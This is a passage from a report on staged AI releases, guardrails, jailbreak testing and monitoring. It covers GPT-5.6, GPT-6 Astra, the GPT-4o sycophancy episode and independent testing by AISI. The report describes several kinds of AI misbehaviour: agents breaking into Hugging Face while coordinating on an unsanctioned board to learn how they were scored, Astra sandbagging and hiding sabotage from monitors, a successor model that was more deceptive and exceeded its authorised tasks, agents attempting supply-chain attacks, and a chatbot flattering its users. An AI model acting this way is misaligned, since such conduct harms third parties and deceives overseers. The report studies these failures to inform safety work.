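OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, less than halfway through the 60 days. The family consists of Sol, the most capable model, the mid-range Terra, and Luna, which is cheap and fast. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities before the announcement. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explained that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would get all three models at first, through the API and Codex. ChatGPT, which had received the previous release first, would get them later.

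Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that the government had approved about 20 companies, and that OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer or to keep the number so low. OpenAI did not disclose the organisations' names or types, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* noted, so outsiders cannot tell whether access went to those with the most to defend.

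OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. It did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limits as the quickest route to a wide release while officials worked out a repeatable process.

The argument about defenders has some merit. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, so a delay could hurt defenders more than attackers. Twenty organisations is also fewer than half the number Anthropic first admitted to Glasswing. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to object. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* pointed out that each week of the preview gave rivals time to court OpenAI's business customers. OpenAI itself cited uncertainty about the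 model's abilities as a reason to release it in phases, so it disagreed with the government mainly about who should control the phases and how narrow they should be.

The request was voluntary, but OpenAI had good reason to agree. Two weeks earlier, the government had made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5.

During the preview, CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The Commerce Department then cleared a wider release. On 9 July GPT-5.6 opened in ChatGPT, Codex and the API, with Sol available in ChatGPT on Plus and higher plans, according to Notebookcheck (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and that he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". If he was right, the review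 was more than a formality. It delayed access for ChatGPT users by 13 days.

### Guardrails in layers

OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 was safe to release because no single guardrail had to stop every attack. It used the same kinds of safeguards as for GPT-5.5, including trained refusals, account reviews and trusted access, and added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity rather than its words. In higher-risk cases, a warning pauses the answer midway while a larger model checks the conversation to determine whether the user may see the answer.

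The GPT-5.6 system card adds that causing severe harm takes several successful steps. OpenAI placed barriers throughout, so that an attacker who completes one step should still fail at a later one. These barriers protect people mainly when OpenAI notices failed tries and restricts the account, so account reviews matter as much as refusals. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and the guardrails let through one try in five at each step. An attacker who gets only one try per step will succeed about three times in 10,000. If the attacker can instead retry each step until it works, the whole attack will take about 25 tries on average.

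OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, to run automated searches for universal jailbreaks. That would take 1,000 A100s about 29 days. Human experts also tested the guardrails and continued during the preview. The preview was also meant to show whether legitimate users could do normal work without too many blocks and delays. Twenty approved partners could show this at least in part, but they had no reason to attack the guardrails as a criminal would.

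In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz doubted that guardrails can cleanly separate defence from attack, because both require much of the same work. He described the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension as a request to "fix this code". Account reviews and trusted access partly answer this objection, since they depend on who is asking and what else that person has done. They help less with a new account that has asked only one ordinary question.

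### The Hugging Face break-in

These guardrails all concern what customers do with a model after release. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that act on their own over many steps, broke into Hugging Face's systems during ExploitGym, an internal test of how well they could exploit software flaws. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be looking for information about how the test was scored more than for the answers.

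The attack happened during OpenAI's own testing, where a staged release offers no protection because it only limits which people can use a model. OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the guardrails on its public products would have prevented the break-in. In that respect, its customers had better-guarded models than its researchers did. The company had monitored internal use and its most advanced training, which it considered the riskiest activities, but not every test in which a model could use tools.

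Meta had a similar problem with a model it was developing. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by US Representative Ted Lieu's office, reports that an independent testing company set up a test wrongly, which let the model reach the internet and hack another organisation's system. Outside testing before release is one of the main safety measures in a staged release, but in this case it created a danger.

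In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company isolated its test environments more strictly and cut riskier work off from the internet. It also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inside the model pass possible problems to slower, more thorough automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

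The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, after Astra's release, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

### Slowing Astra

OpenAI was already developing a stronger model, Astra, which had no part in the break-in. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until suitable safeguards were in place.

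Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the delay might be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. Anthropic had restricted access to its finished Mythos Preview model for the same reason in April, but OpenAI also interrupted work on an unfinished model.

OpenAI did not publish when it would otherwise have released Astra, so the length of the delay is as uncertain as it was for GPT-4. But there is better evidence this time that safety caused the delay, because OpenAI stopped some training altogether, which has no commercial benefit. It also held back its largest planned training run, meant for future versions of Astra, until 28 August.

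By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also worked with experts to test Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built a complete attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

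### Who got GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Unlike the GPT-5.6 partners, the organisations with early access came from OpenAI's own programme. Unlike with GPT-5.5, ChatGPT and API access were planned for the same stage of the release.

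OpenAI opened access for advanced cybersecurity work separately and more slowly. After the first small group of testers, it planned to admit more defenders through Daybreak Blue, the defensive security part of the programme.

OpenAI restricted access to Astra's cybersecurity abilities much as Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, a decision Altman had criticised. In April, OpenAI had argued for "democratized model access" as a way to strengthen defence. It had some grounds for the change, because GPT-5.5 could not complete an attack on well-protected software and Astra could. But Anthropic had given a similar reason for restricting Mythos Preview. OpenAI also had a business interest in vetted access. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer.

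### Astra's guardrails

OpenAI built more of the protection into the model itself with Astra than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. The classifiers had to catch the requests that the model did not refuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra also refused fewer harmless requests while handling unsafe ones better, so the improvement did not come simply from making the model more cautious.

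OpenAI drew on the Hugging Face incident when it tested Astra's own conduct. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems to see whether a model would attack those instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual guardrails, did so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI designed the first test around a failure it already knew about, so its result is better evidence about that failure than about new ones.

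OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra. Whenever Astra uses tools, classifiers check its reasoning and actions for anything the user has not authorised. If they find something in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be asked to review the action before the work continues. In the API, the task stops, because there may be nobody available to review it. A company that runs Astra overnight to update its software could find in the morning that a false alarm had ended the job. OpenAI expected such interruptions, even in work unrelated to cybersecurity, and planned to reduce them over time.

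This monitoring relies heavily on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. One measure is how often a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, because a model that can do this might also be able to hide something. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports rates of 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 1.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on reasoning of the same length, and OpenAI found that Astra had still more control. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes concealed sabotage.

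OpenAI had to instruct the model to behave this way, and found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It also reported that Astra still seemed to have trouble concealing the reasoning needed for complex tasks. Even so, the company was relying more on monitoring while monitoring was becoming less reliable. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that OpenAI would need to strengthen its methods, for instance by also reading a model's internal activity.

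### AISI's test with the guardrails off

Independent evidence for the Critical rating came three months after the release. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), AISI reported that both models had taken over its most difficult simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was well protected and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models did original security research to get through it. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

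In April, GPT-5.5 had succeeded in only one in ten attempts on a smaller, weakly defended network. AISI concluded that its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

AISI switched the guardrails off, so the test did not measure what a ChatGPT subscriber can get from the models. Nobody was defending the network, and an error in the set-up gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to attack. But subscribers use the same underlying model as a handful of vetted testers, so the result still shows how much depends on the guardrails.

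### GPT-6.1 Astra shelved and GPT-6.2 Astra released

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but held it back in late September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) linked the decision to a wider push in the industry to slow the development of more autonomous systems. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, wrote that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

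The fault lay in the model's own behaviour, so better guardrails against misuse would not have solved the problem. It was also a step backwards in the area where OpenAI had just reported its greatest progress. On 3 September the company had described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, and less than four weeks later Astra's successor failed the company's tests. A developer evidently cannot assume that a new version will behave as well as the last one, even when the two share a name and much of their training.

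The decision also shows that OpenAI's tests could stop a release while the company was competing closely with Anthropic and Google. Outsiders could not verify the results, but OpenAI had little to gain from falsely reporting a failure.

OpenAI continued to release smaller models. GPT-6.1 Terra came out on 26 October in Codex, the API and ChatGPT Work (a tool for longer tasks), without first being limited to vetted users. According to OpenAI's release notes (2026), it is not available in ChatGPT's ordinary chat.

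GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, along with a cheaper Sol model. By releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI implied that the model met the standards its predecessor had missed. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The public had waited about ten weeks for a successor to GPT-6 Astra, compared with six weeks between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

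### Keeping the strongest models inside

On 24 November, the Axios report *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* described a debate at both companies about keeping future models for internal use only. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

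Keeping a model internal stops criminals from jailbreaking it and competitors from copying it through distillation. But the Hugging Face incident involved no outside user, and researchers inside a company may give a model more computing power and fewer restrictions than any customer would get. Anthropic similarly told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

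An internal model also gets less outside scrutiny. AISI tested the Astra models after customers had them, and a company has less reason to publish a system card for a model it does not sell. Defenders cannot use an internal model to find flaws before other developers catch up.

Under its rules for Astra, OpenAI treats the start of internal use as a release. A model of this class must pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff can use it, and OpenAI monitors its work from then on. These rules cover the period of internal use, which staged release leaves out, but OpenAI sets the pass mark, and models are getting better at evading its monitors.

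## How well guardrails and staging prevent harm

Developers choose which tests their own models must pass, so attempts by outsiders to break the guardrails are a valuable check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models from several developers since November 2023, and its results are the broadest public evidence on how guardrails compare across companies.

### How long guardrails withstand experts

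UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems. In the jailbreak tests, AISI's staff posed as attackers and found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models with no guardrails, so an attacker would have lost little accuracy by using a protected service.

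AISI measures the strength of guardrails by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons. Breaking the earlier system took 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while breaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI credits the improvement to extra layers of protection, such as classifiers and new kinds of safety training, and to companies' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks quickly.

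*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team, showed that this progress was narrow. One model resisted jailbreaking for about five hours on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. The newest models from different companies lasted from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Biology may be easier to defend than some other fields because fewer people have an innocent reason to ask the most dangerous questions. Companies have also invested the most in defending it.

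| System | Type of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two unnamed systems, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two, six months on | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| One unnamed model, 2025 | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
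| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours, in every round |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from OpenAI's account of AISI's test. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a *New York Times* report based on a visit to the red team, gives the same figure of about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and trying again after OpenAI changed the guardrails. OpenAI acknowledged that AISI succeeded every time, and that some jailbreaks let the model work through long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before the launch, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

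These times are hard to convert into the effort a criminal would need. AISI's testers could read the reasoning of GPT-5.6's safety classifier and see both the exact wording of its policy and, immediately, how it had labelled each attempt. Ordinary users see none of this, and a beginner would need far longer than an expert. But thousands of people can attack a public chatbot for months, and any of them can publish what works. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers develop similar tools, hours of expert labour will become a less useful measure.

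More capable models aren't necessarily better at resisting attacks. AISI and the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition in which people attacked a range of models. They then compared each model's resistance with its score on a difficult science test. Differences in ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes most of the progress to deliberate investment by companies.

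OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of jailbreaks for high-risk biology requests. GPT-5.5 withstood 11.5 per cent of attempts, and the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol withstood only 5.8 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained with new methods for resisting jailbreaks, withstood 97.3 per cent. A fixed set can't show how the model would respond to attacks that nobody has tried yet. Four private red-teaming companies looked for new jailbreaks of Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI found more jailbreaks through its own automated searches and then added protections against them.

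OpenAI tested one of the jailbreaks it found in GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a set of tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 83.6 per cent without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the classifiers on, the jailbroken model solved 10 per cent, and after OpenAI adjusted the guardrails, it solved none. The protection against this jailbreak came almost entirely from the systems around the model, which someone running a downloaded model could leave out.

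Guardrails work much better against people who don't try to get past them. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a demonstration exploit under its standard guardrails and 92 per cent under the relaxed settings for vetted defenders. A user who simply asks for an exploit will almost always fail, and so will many honest security professionals who haven't applied for vetted access.

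AISI's evidence has two gaps that more testing of the same kind would not close. It doesn't name the developers in most of its comparisons, so customers can't tell whose guardrails lasted 30 minutes and whose lasted five hours. It also has no legal power to make a company share a model, and a company with weak guardrails has the most to lose by sharing one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI's access depends on the laboratories' goodwill.

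### Why a slower jailbreak helps

A jailbreak that takes seven hours to find can still do serious harm, especially if its finder shares it. The extra hours are most valuable when the developer can notice the jailbreak and block it. Suppose an attacker needs $S$ hours to find a jailbreak and can use it for $L$ hours before the developer blocks it, after which the search starts again. The share of time in which the attacker has a working jailbreak is

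$$\frac{L}{S+L}$$

| Time until the developer blocks it | 10-minute search | 7-hour search |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 99 per cent | 77 per cent |
| 1 hour | 86 per cent | 12.5 per cent |
| Never, as with open weights | Close to 100 per cent | Close to 100 per cent |

The invented response times in the table show that stronger guardrails and faster responses reinforce each other. Making jailbreaks 42 times slower to find cuts the time an attacker has a working jailbreak by about a fifth if the developer takes a day to respond, and by most of it if the developer responds within an hour. For Astra, OpenAI planned to have a rapid-response team investigate new reports around the clock.

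The formula assumes that every search is as hard as the last. AISI expected to find more jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 similar to those already blocked, which suggests that later searches can be shorter. The formula also assumes that the developer notices the jailbreak, but a careful attacker who uses it rarely and keeps it secret might have it for months. Ease of discovery is therefore one of the four criteria in the draft severity scale that Anthropic published when Fable 5 returned.

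OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks because a significant cyberattack with GPT-5.6 would take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker would have to do far more work. The same reasoning applies to biology, where OpenAI expects a beginner to need repeated help with laboratory problems.

AISI's experiments suggest that beginners gain from this kind of help. People without a scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet. For example, if 20 in 100 people would succeed with the internet alone, about 54 in 100 would succeed with a model. Having a feasible plan is far from having a weapon, but the result shows that guardrails restrict help that search engines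 don't already provide.

AISI doesn't expect guardrails to prevent misuse forever, because the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling. It argues that strong guardrails on the most capable and widely used models create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but criminals can't yet use it cheaply. The benefit depends on how defenders use that time, as it does with the lag between hosted and open models.

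### The GPT-4o update

Jailbreak tests focus on users who mean harm, but a chatbot can also behave badly towards people who use it normally. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The sycophancy came from the rewards OpenAI used in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several signals, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, into a reward for each answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

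For example, suppose someone asks ChatGPT about a plan to leave a job and invest all their savings in a friend's restaurant. In this invented example, a frank answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20 per cent of the reward, the frank answer wins by 0.64 to 0.58. If it counts for 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.58. OpenAI described a similar shift. It believed that the changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

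Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, which generally gave good results. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. Staff had been discussing sycophancy as a risk, but OpenAI had not asked the testers to look for it and had no release test for it. OpenAI went with the automated and A/B results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

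OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so the flattering answers could have reached hundreds of millions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg: someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating hunger.

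By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system instructions, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Users had the faulty version for up to five days.

Hosting made this repair possible, and its speed depended on having system instructions to change while the slower rollback was under way.

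The case also shows that a staged release gives people little protection when one step is too large. OpenAI went from a small trial to everyone in about two days. A release to 1 per cent of users would still have reached about five million people a week, probably enough to produce the same complaints, without exposing the other 99 per cent. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had no particular reason to be wary of the new answers.

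A bigger A/B test alone would not have solved the problem, because the test measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. A trial can only reveal faults that the developer measures or users recognise. UK AISI found in 2026 that a model's sycophancy also depends on how people phrase their messages, so a test with neutrally worded questions could miss flattery that anxious or excited users would receive.

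OpenAI promised to change its reviews by testing for sycophancy before releases and letting behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, block a launch even when the figures looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, sometimes add a volunteer trial phase, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Its decision 17 months later to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of deception, is consistent with the promise about behaviour. Volunteer trials may be less useful than they sound, because people who sign up to test a chatbot are probably more sceptical of it than someone who turns to it during a crisis.

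### What public use and later testing find

Wide release finds rare faults faster than testing does. If a fault appears in a fraction $p$ of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ conversations is $1-(1-p)^n$. That chance reaches 95 per cent when $n$ is about $3/p$, which is about 300,000 conversations for a fault that appears in 1 of every 100,000. If 200 early testers each held 50 conversations a day, they would need a month to reach that number. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 examples of the fault on the first day, all of them seen by real users.

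Public use also changes in ways that a developer may not expect. OpenAI realised only gradually how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But Microsoft had a warning about Bing's Sydney persona, and OpenAI had one about GPT-4o's flattery, and both released their products anyway. Users in Microsoft's Indian trial had complained three months before the wider launch, and OpenAI's own testers had sensed that something was off.

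After a release, outside specialists can find faults that neither the developer nor ordinary users had reported. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after Astra's release, UK AISI announced that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Such an attack reaches its target by tampering with software or services the target relies on. Astra had never attacked the tempting targets in OpenAI's own test, which was based on the Hugging Face break-in, but AISI tested a different kind of attack.

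AISI has also had a testing accident, like those involving OpenAI's and Meta's models. In 2026, it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test. Its later investigation examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. AISI changed how it secures its testing systems and said more work remained.

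### What monitoring catches

Once a model is public, the developer relies on monitoring to notice misuse that the other guardrails missed. Developers describe some of what they find in threat reports, which usually explain who ran a group of banned accounts and what they were trying to do. In 2024, for example, OpenAI described state-backed hackers that it and Microsoft had stopped. These reports show that monitoring catches some serious attackers, and they give other companies details to look for.

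A developer's published reports on the groups it bans can't show what share of attackers it catches. If a company bans 40 criminal groups in a year, it has missed 10 if its monitoring detects 80 per cent of such groups, and 360 if it detects 10 per cent. The published report would look the same in both cases. A rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection. The groups that get caught are also likely to be the more careless ones, so their methods may be a poor guide to those of the most skilled attackers.

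OpenAI's tests of its monitoring give a better idea of how much it misses, because the company knows in advance which test conversations are dangerous. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI collected difficult examples from real use, past investigations and artificial conversations, and had experts check them. It then measured recall, the share of dangerous examples that the system flags.

| Field | Checking the request | Checking the answer | Both together |
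|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7 per cent | 89.7 per cent | 94.8 per cent |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9 per cent | 79.8 per cent | 80.6 per cent |

The system missed 19.4 per cent of dangerous cybersecurity examples, or about one in five. Its two checks tend to fail on the same conversations. The check on requests missed 25.1 per cent of the cybersecurity examples and the check on answers missed 20.2 per cent. If their errors were independent, only about 5 per cent would have got past both. Adding the check on requests to the check on answers improved recall by less than one percentage point.

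A common argument for layered guardrails, that an attack has to beat each layer separately, is weaker when the layers share a weakness, because an attack that exploits it gets through all of them. OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. Reviews of an account's behaviour over weeks may also catch what checks on single conversations miss.

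OpenAI chose hard examples, so recall is probably higher on more obvious misuse. It could be lower on new kinds of misuse, since some of the examples came from cases its investigators already knew about. In a more demanding test, outsiders would imitate misuse realistically but harmlessly from ordinary accounts, without warning the monitoring staff, and count how many accounts the company restricted. AISI has begun related tests inside companies, where one of its teams tries to get past the monitors that detect misbehaviour by the models themselves.

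Coverage also varies between channels. OpenAI doesn't monitor Astra's own misbehaviour in its Chat Completions API, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. In another form of the API, some customers send each request with nothing linking it to the previous one. The system can still raise an alert about such a request, but it can't reconstruct the whole task or pause it automatically. OpenAI also warns that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

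### Harms that take months

Some harms develop too slowly for any stage of these releases to reveal. A person who talks to a chatbot every evening might gradually see less of friends, or come to rely on its approval before making decisions, though each conversation could look harmless. Google's subscribers waited 13 days after the announcement for Gemini 4 Argon, and ChatGPT's users waited just as long for GPT-5.6, so even a perfect study of the early users would have had less than two weeks of evidence.

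Many people could be affected, since UK AISI found that more than a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. The figure doesn't measure how often such use does harm, and some of these people may have felt better afterwards or had nobody else to talk to.

Usage records alone can't show whether a chatbot makes people lonely. If heavy users are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have turned to it. Researchers can separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to different versions of a chatbot, or to none, and following them for months. AISI lists randomised trials of emotional dependence among its methods. Such trials take longer than many models stay current. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 seven weeks after GPT-5.4, so the company could replace a model several times during a six-month trial.

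Developers therefore use quicker substitutes. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI gave personal advice more weight in its safety work, and it now scores models on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm before release. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored better than GPT-5.1 on all three. Later tests include simulated users who press the model over the course of a conversation. These methods can detect replies that encourage dependence, which would probably have helped with GPT-4o, but not whether a real person becomes dependent on a model whose individual replies all seem reasonable.

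Staging offers little protection against slow harms. Hosting still helps, because a developer that learns about such a harm after a year can change the service for everyone, though it can't undo the harm already done. Withdrawing a model works well when an update is faulty, but it may also distress people who have grown attached to the model, so its drawbacks grow the longer people have used it.

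### The cases compared

The table below covers only problems that became public, and some of the fixes it lists were more complete than others. A rollback removed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o completely, but after the reported jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 were blocked, similar ones could still be found. Problems found before release did not affect users, except by delaying their access. When problems were found after release, developers could act within days or weeks on models they hosted, but Meta could do very little about LLaMA, which it did not host.

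| Case | Problem | Stage at which it came to light | Who found or reported it | Time to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights leaked | Access for approved researchers | Someone posted a public link | None possible for copies already out |
| Bing, 2023 | Sydney persona | Trial in India, then limited public launch | Users and journalists | About three months from the first complaints to a limit on conversations; months more to restore long ones |
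| Gemini, 2024 | Inaccurate pictures of people | Public release | Users | Google paused pictures of people three weeks after the feature's launch |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Sycophancy | Hints in expert testing, then full public release | Testers, then users | About three days to new instructions, five to a full rollback |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Universal cybersecurity jailbreak | Testing before release | AISI | Changes before launch, which AISI could not verify |
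| Fable 5, 2026 | Bypass of cybersecurity guardrails | First days of public release | Researchers at Amazon | 19 days offline, then a new classifier |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Universal cybersecurity jailbreaks | Repeated testing before wide release | AISI | OpenAI addressed the reported ones by launch; AISI expected more |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face | Internal testing | Hugging Face and OpenAI, with a later investigation by METR | Two-week pause in some training while OpenAI tightened controls |
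| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Deception and exceeding authorised tasks | Testing before release | OpenAI | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks later |

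## What staging does to access and competition

AISI and researchers at Amazon found some of the worst faults in recent hosted models, but AISI tested with OpenAI's cooperation, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic. Researchers without such ties can use only what the developer offers the public, on the developer's terms.

### What answers alone can show

Most outside researchers have only black-box access to a hosted model, which lets them send requests and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares this with deeper kinds of access. White-box access lets a tester train the model further and inspect its weights and the numbers it computes while producing an answer. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and runs the model, such as its code, training data and internal test results.

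If a chatbot refuses all 10,000 dangerous requests a researcher sends it, the model may have learned to refuse, or a filter may have blocked the requests before they reached the model. If a filter blocked them, the same model could be dangerous in a product without that filter. The requests also cover a tiny share of the possible wordings. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault. A tester with white-box access could train the refusals away and measure what the model can still do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

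Developers could give researchers deeper access without handing over the weights by running the researchers' programs on the model for them, much as Shevlane proposed in 2022.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. Testing a model's answers shows how the system would behave in practice, works on any kind of model and carries less risk than stronger access. This defence is good for audits of what a product does for its users, but weaker for audits of what an attacker could get from the model after a jailbreak, which depends on abilities the guardrails normally hide.

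### Terms that forbid tests

Even black-box testing can break a developer's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. A ban on trying to produce harmful output also covers people who do so to report the problem. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Some researchers therefore picked less important risks to study, or shared their findings only with close contacts.

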